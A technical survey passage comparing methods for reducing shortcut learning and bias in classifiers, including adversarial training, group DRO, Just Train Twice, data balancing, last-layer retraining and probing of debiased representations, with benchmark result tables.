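In their 2022 paper on adversaries that also receive the correct label, Han and colleagues compared adaptive sampling with adversarial training. For each method, they chose the fairest version that lost no more than a set amount of accuracy on the development data. With a limit of 5%, adaptive sampling reached 74.2% accuracy on Moji with a gap of 9.5, while the best adversarial method reached 72.4% with a gap of 4.1. Adversarial training can therefore remove more bias if some loss of accuracy is acceptable. Raising the limit to 10% made no difference to adaptive sampling, which had already reached its smallest gap.

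The adversaries were much less reliable. A standard adversary averaged 68.1% accuracy on Moji, with a standard deviation of 10.1 points over five runs, compared with 0.6 for adaptive sampling. A developer would probably have to train the adversary several times and discard the failures, which increases the total training time.

### Using an adversary to choose the weights

Petrović, Nikolić and colleagues (2020), in *FAIR*, combine the two ideas differently. One network gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, a second predicts the label $y$, and a third predicts the sensitive attribute $s$. For an example with input $x$ and weight $w$, the objective is

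$$w\left(\alpha \log P(s \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x)\right)$$

The weighting network and the label predictor minimize this objective, while the attribute predictor maximizes it. The expression in brackets doesn't depend on $w$, so the best weight is 1 if the expression is negative and 0 if it is positive. The ideal solution is therefore a form of data filtering that keeps an example if the loss for predicting its label is less than $\alpha$ times the loss for predicting its attribute. Examples that conflict with a shortcut often have a high label loss, so this rule may discard some of the examples that the $1-b$ rule keeps.

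Petrović and colleagues tested the method on tables of personal data. On the Adult dataset, the task is to predict whether a person earns more than \$50,000, and gender is the sensitive attribute. The table gives one of the best results for each method. AUC measures how well the model ranks people by income class, and the gap is the difference between men and women in the share of high earners the model correctly identifies.

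| Method | AUC | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights for each group | 0.849 | 0.005 |
| Adversary on the representation | 0.886 | 0.071 |
| Weights chosen with an adversary | 0.875 | 0.039 |

Fixed weights gave the smallest gap, the adversary gave the highest AUC, and the combined method fell between them. Petrović and colleagues prefer their own method because it produced more of the models that no other model beat on every measure. This is weak evidence because they tried four versions of their method, which gave it more chances to produce such models. The evidence is stronger on hospital readmission data, where all six such models came from their method.

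### More recent comparisons

Newer studies tend to cover only some of the methods. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?*, compared AFLite, an adversarial filtering method, with two methods based on a bias-only model. They trained RoBERTa-large on the TORQUE and MATRES datasets to work out the order of events in a text. One shortcut in this task is to assume that events happened in the order the text mentions them. The bias-only model received the events without the surrounding text. The table gives F1 scores, and "conflicting" means the average over several sets of examples that contradict a shortcut.

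| Training | TORQUE, all | TORQUE, conflicting | MATRES, all | MATRES, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.7 | 73.6 | 44.9 | 31.8 |
| AFLite | 75.8 | 72.3 | 43.4 | 32.7 |
| Product of experts | 65.8 | 68.4 | 45.3 | 32.3 |
| Learned-mixin | 74.8 | 72.5 | 45.0 | 32.9 |
| Added examples | 76.1 | 74.2 | 45.5 | 32.9 |

Filtering and both bias-only methods did worse than ordinary training on the conflicting examples in TORQUE, and gained at most about a point on MATRES. The last row shows Fang and colleagues' own method, which uses a language model to write new training examples that contradict the shortcuts. It had the highest or joint highest score in every column, but never beat ordinary training by more than 1.1 points.

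*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Invariant Representation Learning for Addressing Subgroup Underrepresentation* (2023) reports that, on images, fixed weights that make all groups count equally gave only a limited improvement on examples that conflict with the spurious correlation. Group DRO, which changes the weights during training, helped more. Learning a representation that doesn't vary between domains, which is also the goal of many adversarial methods, failed because the representation also picked up that correlation.

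In their 2026 comparison, Delzer and Bender tested group DRO against DFR, which retrains a network's last layer on a small balanced subset. Both methods had the same number of examples from the rarest groups, but group DRO also used the rest of the training data. Group DRO usually corrected the shortcut better but took longer to train. It tended to help less than counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds new conflicting examples, or a method that penalizes the network's sensitivity to the shortcut. Delzer and Bender had expected more from group DRO because of its reputation as one of the best correction methods.

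## Tests on benchmarks with labelled groups

Some benchmarks record the value of a known shortcut for every example. Researchers can divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut value, and measure accuracy on each group. Work on these benchmarks has produced methods that weight training examples based on a network's mistakes.

### The four benchmarks

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) introduced Waterbirds, made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, and defined the groups now used for CelebA and MultiNLI. Its version of MultiNLI has about half of the original training pairs, and the shortcut is whether the hypothesis contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". In the fourth benchmark, CivilComments, a classifier decides whether an online comment is toxic, and the shortcut is whether the comment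 mentions an identity such as female, Black or Muslim.

The table gives the number of training examples in each group, as counted by Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. (Their own table swaps the two kinds of bird.)

| Dataset | Label | Group sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird | 3,498 on land, 184 on water |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird | 1,057 on water, 56 on land |
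| CelebA | Blond | 22,880 women, 1,387 men |
| CelebA | Not blond | 71,629 women, 66,874 men |
| CivilComments | Toxic | 17,784 with an identity, 12,731 without |
| CivilComments | Not toxic | 90,337 with an identity, 148,186 without |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction | 11,158 with a negation, 57,498 without |
| MultiNLI | Entailment | 1,521 with a negation, 67,376 without |
| MultiNLI | Neutral | 1,992 with a negation, 66,630 without |

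Average accuracy can hide complete failure on small groups. In the Waterbirds training set, the background matches the bird in 95% of the images, so a classifier that used only the background would be 95% accurate on that set but wrong on every image in the other 5%. On CelebA, a classifier that always predicted "not blond" would be 85% accurate. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group. If the mix of groups changes after deployment but the examples within each group stay similar, overall accuracy can't fall below this figure.

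Worst-group accuracy can be noisy because the worst group is often tiny. The margins of error that Sagawa and colleagues give for CelebA imply that its test set has only about 180 blond men, so misclassifying one more of them lowers the group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

### Group distributionally robust optimization

Group DRO, the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on these groups, trains directly for the worst group. If $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$ and $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, the network minimizes

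$$\max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i$$

The method keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. After computing the loss $\ell$ on an example from group $g$, it multiplies $q_g$ by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then multiplies the example's gradient by $q_g$. A group gains weight while its loss is high. Training takes less than 5% longer than usual, but every training example needs a group label.

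The method works only if something stops the network from fitting its training set perfectly. The table gives worst-group accuracy for ordinary training and then for group DRO. The models are ResNet-50, a standard image network, for the two image datasets and BERT for MultiNLI.

| Setting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained to convergence | 60.0, 76.9 | 41.1, 41.1 | 65.7, 66.4 |
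| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3, 84.6 | 37.8, 86.7 | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7, 86.0 | 25.0, 88.3 | 66.0, 77.7 |

With standard settings, the networks correctly classified at least 99% of the training examples even in their worst group. This left group DRO with hardly any loss to shift between groups, just as the effect of ordinary weights fades in large networks. A strong L2 penalty or early stopping leaves some training errors, which fall on the rare groups under ordinary training but are spread more evenly by group DRO. On MultiNLI, early stopping helped but a stronger L2 penalty didn't.

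Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues allowed for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant they tuned. This raised worst-group accuracy under the L2 penalty from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

They also compared group DRO with fixed weights, which they applied by sampling every group equally often. After tuning, fixed weights raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA. Group DRO raised it to 91.4% and 88.9%, respectively. On MultiNLI, fixed weights lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%, while group DRO raised it to 77.7%.

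For some networks, no fixed weights can match group DRO. Suppose there are two examples and three possible solutions. One solution is a compromise with a loss of 0.6 on both examples, and each of the others has a loss of 0 on one example and 1 on the other. The compromise has the lowest worst-case loss. But however the weight is divided between the examples, one of the other solutions has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so the compromise never minimises the weighted loss. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar counterexample, and prove that suitable weights exist when the loss is convex, as in logistic regression.

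### Weights from a biased network's mistakes

Group labels are expensive, so other methods try to find the conflicting examples automatically. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, propose a very simple procedure:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop after a small number of epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies, called the error set.
3. Train a new network in which each example in the error set appears $\lambda$ times per epoch and every other example appears once.

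Just Train Twice gives a weight of $\lambda$ to the training examples that its first network misclassifies and a weight of 1 to the rest. Like the general bias-only model of Utama and colleagues, this network is a weakened copy of the main one, but its confidence doesn't affect the weights.

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) trains a biased network and a debiased network side by side. The biased network's loss is $(1 - p^q)/q$, where $p$ is its probability for the correct label and $q$ is a constant between 0 and 1. This multiplies the usual cross-entropy gradient by $p^q$. If $q = 0.7$, an example with $p = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its gradient and one with $p = 0.1$ keeps only 20%, so training amplifies whatever the biased network learns first.

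If $\ell_B$ and $\ell_D$ are the cross-entropy losses of the biased and debiased networks on an example, the debiased network trains with the weight

$$w = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D}$$

Nam and colleagues call this weight the relative difficulty. Suppose the debiased network gives the correct label a probability of 0.6. If the biased network gives it 0.99, as it might on an aligned example, the weight is 0.02. If the biased network gives it 0.05, the weight is 0.85.

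Both methods assume that networks learn the shortcut before the task. Nam and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits in which colour matched the digit 99% of the time. A network trained to recognise the digits scored 50.3% on test images where colour and digit were unrelated, compared with 96.4% for one trained on unbiased images. When they trained a network to recognise the colour instead, the correlation did no harm. A correlated feature therefore seems to do harm only when it is easier to learn than the task.

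Learning from Failure raised accuracy on the digits from 50.3% to 74.0%, slightly above group DRO's 71.3%. The gain depended on amplifying the bias. When the biased network was trained with ordinary cross-entropy instead, it also learned some of the task, and the method's accuracy was only 49.9%. On CelebA, the method raised accuracy on conflicting images from 52.5% to 81.2%, close to group DRO's 83.4%. These results are for ResNet-18, a smaller network than the one Sagawa and colleagues used, and they are not worst-group accuracies.

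Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues compared the two methods on all four benchmarks. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in parentheses. Their version of CivilComments has 16 overlapping groups, two for each of eight identities.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.6 (97.3) | 47.2 (95.6) | 67.9 (82.4) | 57.4 (92.6) |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 (91.2) | 77.2 (85.1) | 70.2 (80.8) | 58.8 (92.5) |
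| Just Train Twice | 86.7 (93.3) | 81.1 (88.0) | 72.6 (78.6) | 69.3 (91.1) |
| Group DRO | 91.4 (93.5) | 88.9 (92.9) | 77.7 (81.4) | 69.9 (88.9) |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. It did best with a stable error set. Recomputing the set every 50 epochs during the second round of training gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.6% on Waterbirds, while recomputing it every 20 epochs gave 72.1%. Learning from Failure changes its weights at every step, which may partly explain its lower scores.

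### What the error set contains

On Waterbirds, the error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, the group on which ordinary training did worst. But those birds made up only 19% of the set, and landbirds on water made up about 27%. More than half of the set were waterbirds on water, where the shortcut gives the right answer. The first network probably missed them because waterbirds are less common than landbirds.

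When Liu and colleagues removed these aligned examples from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every example in the set with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%. The method therefore seems to work by changing the proportions of the groups, and some of its benefit comes from balancing the two labels.

On MultiNLI, the error set was much less informative. It contained 67% of the worst group, but that group made up only 2.2% of the set, compared with 1.0% of the training data.

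### Dependence on validation data with group labels

Neither method uses group labels to train the network, but both rely on them to choose settings such as $\lambda$ and the number of epochs. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues repeated the tuning with average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. The table shows the effect on worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Dataset | Tuned on average accuracy | Tuned on worst-group accuracy |
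|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | Waterbirds | 62.5 | 86.7 |
| Just Train Twice | CelebA | 40.6 | 81.1 |
| Learning from Failure | Waterbirds | 44.1 | 78.0 |
| Learning from Failure | CelebA | 24.4 | 77.2 |

All four scores in the third column are lower than those for ordinary training in the previous table, although tuning that baseline also used group labels. Tuning on average accuracy tends to select weaker regularization and longer training, and the effect of the weights fades under those conditions.

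The labelled set can be small. Just Train Twice reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images and 82.2% on CelebA with 993. With half as many labelled images on Waterbirds, it dropped to 76.0%. Even with a small set, these methods require the developer to know which shortcut to label.

### Plain balancing with equal tuning

Idrissi and colleagues tested whether these methods do better than balancing the data by reweighting or subsampling. Reweighting changes how often each example is sampled during training, and subsampling deletes examples until every class or group is the size of the smallest. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times. They used ResNet-50 and BERT, and tuned every method on worst-group validation accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

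| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Just Train Twice | 85.6 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 |
| Classes reweighted | 86.1 | 82.9 | 68.0 | 67.5 |
| Classes subsampled | 82.4 | 79.9 | 64.9 | 51.2 |
| Groups reweighted | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Groups subsampled | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

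The most striking difference from the earlier studies is in the first row, where ordinary training reached 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 47.2% in *Just Train Twice*, and 85.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 72.6%. The wider search for settings probably explains much of this difference. Against this stronger baseline, Just Train Twice helped only on CivilComments, where class reweighting did equally well without needing a first network or group labels for training.

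Small differences in this table mean little. MultiNLI has almost equal numbers of each label, so class subsampling deletes only 309 of its 206,175 pairs. Yet class subsampling scores 2.7 points below ordinary training, and almost all of that gap must come from tuning and random variation.

Tuning without group labels lowered worst-group accuracy for every method, by 10 to 24 points on average. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for choosing the model than for training it.

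### Where subsampling matched or beat reweighting

When the aim was to balance groups, subsampling scored 1.3 to 1.5 points higher than reweighting on the image datasets and 0.2 to 0.7 points lower on the text datasets. All four differences are within the variation between runs, so the two methods performed about equally.

Reweighting didn't improve worst-group accuracy over subsampling, which is surprising given how much data subsampling discards. Subsampling keeps 224 images from Waterbirds, 5,548 from CelebA, 9,126 pairs from MultiNLI and 50,924 comments. By Kish's formula, weights that make the groups count equally would have effective sample sizes of about 650, 20,000, 28,000 and 105,000. The smallest groups probably limit worst-group accuracy, and both methods use the same examples from them.

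Without early stopping or a strong L2 penalty, subsampling's average worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points, compared with 12 for reweighting. This is consistent with the theory that the effect of weights fades, while deleting examples permanently changes the solution. Subsampling also took a median of 5 minutes per epoch instead of 33.

Subsampling to balance classes did worse than reweighting on every dataset, with the largest gap on CivilComments (51.2% compared with 67.5%). Idrissi and colleagues advise against subsampling classes and suggest that random deletion can remove too many examples from a group that is already small.

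Both ways of balancing groups fell more than 8 points short of group DRO on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the shortcut, since only 7% of the hypotheses contain one of the four negation words. Balancing the six groups raises the share of examples with a negation word to 50%. Weights of $p(y)/p(y \mid z)$, where $y$ is the label and $z$ is the presence of a negation word, would also break the link between negation and the label, but would leave that share at 7%. Their effective sample size would be about 93% of the data, compared with 13% for equal groups. The poor results on MultiNLI may therefore be due to giving the groups equal weight and not to reweighting itself.

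### Retraining only the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) propose changing only a trained network's last layer, which combines the features from the earlier layers into a prediction. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), first trains the whole network in the ordinary way, then freezes the earlier layers and fits a new last layer by logistic regression on a small, held-out set with groups of equal size. The "reweighting" refers to features, although balancing the held-out set is also a form of subsampling.

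The idea came from an experiment on variants of Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on images with different backgrounds, then replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Test with backgrounds | Test on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to bird | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches | 38.4 | 94.0 |
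| Grey background | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even the network trained without any conflicting images classified the birds almost perfectly once the background was removed. It had learned the necessary features, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background. If this is typical, an encoder can learn the features it needs even when the predictions depend heavily on a shortcut. Developers may then not need to erase the shortcut from the representation, as adversarial training aims to do.

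These networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which probably taught them many of the features for recognising birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained smaller networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and the object to classify in the bottom half. When the 0 or 1 always matched the label during training, the networks scored 0% on images where it didn't. A new last layer still gave high accuracy if the bottom half showed another digit or an item of clothing. Accuracy was much lower with photographs of cars and trucks, which are harder to learn.

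*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) lists benchmark scores from earlier papers. DFR's worst-group accuracy is 92.1% on Waterbirds and 86.9% on CelebA, compared with 90.7% and 89.3% for group DRO. So retraining only the last layer can do about as well as reweighting the training of a whole network. However, Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining the layer on the original training set gave significantly worse results than using new data.

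The method can't help if the encoder never learned the genuine feature, and LaBonte and Muthukumar note that theory doesn't yet justify assuming that it has. In the XOR model they analyse, a strong enough shortcut suppresses the genuine feature, so a new last layer would have little to use. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, add that a few examples can't represent all the variety within a group, and that several shortcuts divide the data into even smaller groups. With two labels and three yes-or-no shortcuts, for example, there are 16 groups to balance.

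### Balancing classes during long fine-tuning

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) helps explain why class balancing gives mixed results. The researchers compared three ways of balancing classes: sampling rare classes more often, giving them more weight in the loss, and deleting examples from common classes. They fine-tuned BERT and the newer image network ConvNeXt-V2 without early stopping, and on CelebA they trained for about three times as many steps as usual.

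On CelebA and CivilComments, both sampling and loss weights improved worst-group accuracy at first, but it then collapsed to a level no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the networks overfitted the smallest group in the rarer class, such as blond men, because training repeats those examples or weights them so heavily. Well-tuned early stopping seemed to prevent the collapse, which may be why Idrissi and colleagues got good results from class reweighting.

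The effect of deletion depended on which class contained the small group. On Waterbirds, balancing the classes removes about 70% of the landbirds, leaving about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, and worst-group accuracy fell. On CelebA, the blond men belong to the smaller class, so balancing deletes none of them and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%, and worst-group accuracy rose. Idrissi and colleagues had found almost no change on CelebA, but they used a different network and stopped training early.

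LaBonte and colleagues also tried a compromise that deletes only some examples from the larger class and balances the rest by sampling. The compromise beat all three methods on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but deletion alone was still best on CelebA. They also found that larger pretrained models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, but only with a suitable form of class balancing.

### Methods and tests from 2026

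Recent methods still try to find hidden groups from a network's mistakes. Garg and colleagues build these groups into the classifier. Their method trains a network, then splits each class into an easy branch for the examples the network gets right and a hard branch for those it gets wrong. It then retrains the network to predict both the class and the branch, and can repeat the split. At test time, the predicted branch shows whether an input resembles the easy or the hard examples of its class. The hard branches captured 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men. Garg and colleagues report worst-group accuracy equal or close to that of the best existing methods.

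They also derive how many of a network's mistakes should be conflicting examples. If the shortcut is right for a share $\rho$ of the examples and the network follows it except for a share $\varepsilon$ of the time, the proportion is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

For $\rho = 0.95$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the formula gives 72%. The corresponding figure for the error set of Just Train Twice on Waterbirds was only about 46%. The formula assumes that the network follows the shortcut equally often for every label, but this network often misclassified waterbirds on water.

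*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the training examples into two halves by how much closer each example's representation is to the average for its own class than to the average for the other class. It trains the network to use features that work equally well in both halves. It then retrains the last layer of every saved version of the network on group-balanced validation data and chooses the version that does best after retraining. Its average worst-group accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. But the main comparison uses scores from papers with different training procedures. Scores for ordinary training on Waterbirds alone range from 60.0% to 85.5% between papers, so a 3-point improvement is weak evidence that the method is better.

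The method of Jo and colleagues, which favours training images that resemble conflicting validation images, measures the resemblance with optimal transport. This technique finds the cheapest way to turn the training distribution into a reference distribution weighted towards the conflicting validation images. The cost of matching two images depends on how different their pretrained features are. The solution gives each training image $i$ a number $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image counted more. The image's weight is proportional to

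$$e^{-f_i/\tau}$$

A smaller $\tau$ makes the weights more unequal. The calculation matches images only within the same class, because otherwise a waterbird on water might match a landbird on water through their shared background. The calculation takes seconds, and the classifier needs only one round of training. Jo and colleagues report that, of the methods they compared, theirs had the best worst-group accuracy on standard benchmarks and on data with wrong labels.

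Delzer and Bender's reproducibility study suggests that results on these benchmarks may be too optimistic for applications such as medical imaging. Benchmark validation sets usually contain plenty of examples from the rare groups, by design or because the sets are large. Delzer and Bender kept the same strong shortcuts in the validation data of their small image datasets, which is why they had trouble choosing training settings.

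They also tested whether software could supply the missing group labels, using a tool that clusters images by the regions that most influenced the network's prediction. The tool had difficulty with complex features and very small groups, which are the cases where a developer would most need it.

Delzer and Bender didn't test Just Train Twice or Learning from Failure. They also helped develop counterfactual knowledge distillation, the method that performed best in their comparison. This method has an advantage when validation data is scarce, because it selects a model by how often a human or another model accepts its edited images as valid, rather than by validation accuracy.

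## What reweighted models still encode

A model with a higher HANS score may have stopped representing word overlap, or it may still represent overlap but rely on it less when choosing a label. HANS can't distinguish between these cases because it tests only the model's answers.

The HANS score also depends on more than word overlap. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compared HANS with MultiNLI pairs whose premise contains more than 80% of the hypothesis words. RoBERTa-large recognised 93.6% of the non-entailed pairs in this MultiNLI subset but only 56.2% of those in HANS. They point out that HANS requires grammar that is rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive voice, so a model could improve on HANS just by handling such sentences better. Grammar probably doesn't fully explain the low HANS scores, since BERT also fails on ordinary SNLI pairs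 with complete overlap.

### Probing and the compression score

Probing tests what information a network's representations contain. Researchers freeze the trained network, record its representation of each example, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the examples from them. For the overlap shortcut, the property is whether the premise contains every word of the hypothesis.

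A probe's accuracy can be misleading, because the probe may learn the property itself instead of extracting it from the model's representations. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained probes on the lowest layer of a language model. One probe predicted each word's part of speech with 93.7% accuracy. Another predicted tags that the researchers had randomly assigned to words, with 96.3% accuracy.

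Voita and Titov instead measure how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so confident correct predictions cost almost nothing. Their online code works as follows:

1. Send a small first block of labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each, where $K$ is the number of possible labels.
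2. Train a probe on all the labels sent so far. The receiver can train an identical one.
3. Use the probe's predictions to encode the next, larger block.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all $n$ labels have arrived.

If $L$ is the total number of bits, the compression score is

$$C = \frac{n \log_2 K}{L}$$

A score of 1 means the representations didn't help. With two labels, a score of 4 means each label took a quarter of a bit to encode on average. The score is high when a probe can learn the property from few examples. In the part-of-speech experiment, the real tags took 173,000 bits to encode and the random ones 302,000, although the probe was more accurate on the random ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses this kind of probing.

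### Debiasing can make a shortcut easier to extract

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, applied this score to debiased BERT models. Each linear probe predicted one of three properties: whether the premise contains all the hypothesis words, whether the hypothesis copies a run of words from the premise, or whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. They gave each probe equal numbers of examples with and without the property, and trained every BERT model five times.

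The table shows their main results on MultiNLI. Each HANS column gives accuracy on the non-entailed pairs that match the probe. The reweighting method is debiased focal loss, and its bias-only model is either TinyBERT or a classifier given overlap features.

| Model | Compression, all words shared | HANS, reordered words | Compression, copied run | HANS, copied run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random parameters | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
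| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Focal loss, overlap features | 4.0 | 67.4 | 4.4 | 28.4 |
| Focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3 | 4.6 | 45.9 |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT | 3.6 | 63.5 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning makes overlap much easier to extract, and every debiasing method makes it easier still. When TinyBERT is trained with the focal loss, the number of bits needed to encode a label in the first probing task falls from about 0.31 to 0.21, a drop several times the variation between runs. Compression rose further when Mendelson and Belinkov raised the focal loss exponent from 1 to 4, which makes the weights more unequal.

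The pattern is weaker elsewhere. For negation in FEVER, compression rose only from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31. On SNLI, the focal loss with a fixed TinyBERT lowered the overlap score from 4.6 to 4.1 and still improved accuracy on HANS.

Mendelson and Belinkov also report that the methods with the largest gains on challenge sets tend to have the highest compression. The correlations range from −0.26 to 0.76 and are positive in six of seven comparisons. But each comparison covers only six to eight models, and none of the correlations is significant at the 5% level. The finding that debiasing often raises compression is therefore better supported than the claim that larger gains come with higher compression.

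Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, ran the same probes on BERT trained with the basic $1-b$ weights. They used TinyBERT to identify the shortcut for all their debiased models. The table gives compression scores and accuracies for MultiNLI.

| Training | All words shared | Copied run | Negation | MultiNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.29 | 3.21 | 2.44 | 84.2 | 61.2 |
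| Reweighting | 3.68 | 3.66 | 2.53 | 82.6 | 66.2 |
| Product of experts | 3.68 | 3.82 | 2.47 | 81.6 | 67.3 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.34 | 4.03 | 2.70 | 84.2 | 64.9 |
| Contrastive method | 2.79 | 2.76 | 1.88 | 84.2 | 68.3 |

Reweighting made both kinds of overlap easier to extract, but its effect on negation is within the variation between runs. Confidence regularization has the highest compression but the smallest improvement on HANS, which also counts against a close link between compression and improvement on HANS.

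Lyu and colleagues' own method, in the last row, adds a loss that pulls together the representations of examples with the same label but dissimilar shortcut features, and pushes apart those with different labels but similar shortcut features. It lowered every compression score and had the best HANS accuracy, so a model doesn't need to represent the shortcut more clearly to rely on it less. But its overlap score is still well above the 1.9 that Mendelson and Belinkov measured for pretrained BERT, so the model still encodes much of the shortcut information.

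### Shortcuts that the task needs

Mendelson and Belinkov conclude that unbiased predictions are a poor sign of unbiased representations, though they add that more extractable information isn't necessarily bad. A model may need to detect negation, for example, to interpret it.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shortcut. A feature is necessary for a label if replacing it would probably change that label, and sufficient if adding it to an example with a different label would probably produce that label. The director's name in a film review is neither. The word "not" in a hypothesis is often necessary but not sufficient, because its effect depends on the rest of the sentence. Word overlap is similar, since replacing a shared word usually breaks the entailment. A good model has to represent features like these to combine them with others.

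To compare the two kinds, they added "!!" to some MultiNLI hypotheses so that the punctuation usually indicated the neutral label. They then trained RoBERTa-large in several ways and measured compression for both overlap and punctuation.

| Training | Word overlap | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Down-sampling | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |

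Overlap remained at least as easy to extract after every method, as their explanation predicts. They also say debiasing makes the irrelevant punctuation harder to extract, but only down-sampling had a large effect, and the focal loss had none. Even after down-sampling, a probe detected the punctuation with 97.7% accuracy.

### Using information and removing it

Reweighting aims to make the output depend less on the shortcut, but the weighted loss does not reward the encoder for discarding it. Adversarial training does penalize the encoder for keeping the shortcut, although some information often remains. A high compression score therefore indicates failure for adversarial training but not necessarily for reweighting. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021), for instance, uses the online code to evaluate adversarial removal.

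Removing a necessary feature can damage the model. Joshi and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect word overlap from the model's representation, deleted the direction the classifier used, and repeated the process about 300 times. Overlap became much harder to detect, but accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap also fell sharply. Removing information about punctuation in the same way did little harm.

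*UNMASK* reports a similar contrast for another method that erases linear information. Erasing shortcut features lowered BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI by about 15 points. On CivilComments, where many of the shortcuts are mentions of demographic groups, it raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 65.4%.

Ravichander and colleagues point out that probing can't show whether a classifier uses the information it encodes. *UNMASK* measures use more directly. A language model edits each input to remove a suspected shortcut without changing the correct label, and the researchers record how much the classifier's probability for the label associated with the shortcut falls. In a check of 100 edited inputs, 94 kept the correct label. The edits may also change other things, so the measured effect is approximate.

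BERT relied on nine of the ten MultiNLI features that predicted a label, and RoBERTa relied on six. Retraining only the last layer on balanced groups reduced BERT's average reliance by 62%. The encoder was frozen, so its representations and any probe's results on them stayed the same. The product of experts reduced reliance by 52% on average, but with a standard deviation of 23 points.

Lower reliance didn't always improve worst-group accuracy. For BERT, retraining the last layer raised it from 59.0% to 71.8% on CivilComments but lowered it from 62.1% to 37.9% on MultiNLI.

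Encoded shortcuts matter most when someone reuses the model. A new last layer trained on data with the same shortcut could easily learn to rely on it again. If the shortcut is a protected attribute, anyone with access to the representations might be able to infer it. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) studies a related case, in which a second model learns to imitate a debiased one. It compares the two models' attention and internal circuits to explain why the debiasing may not carry over.

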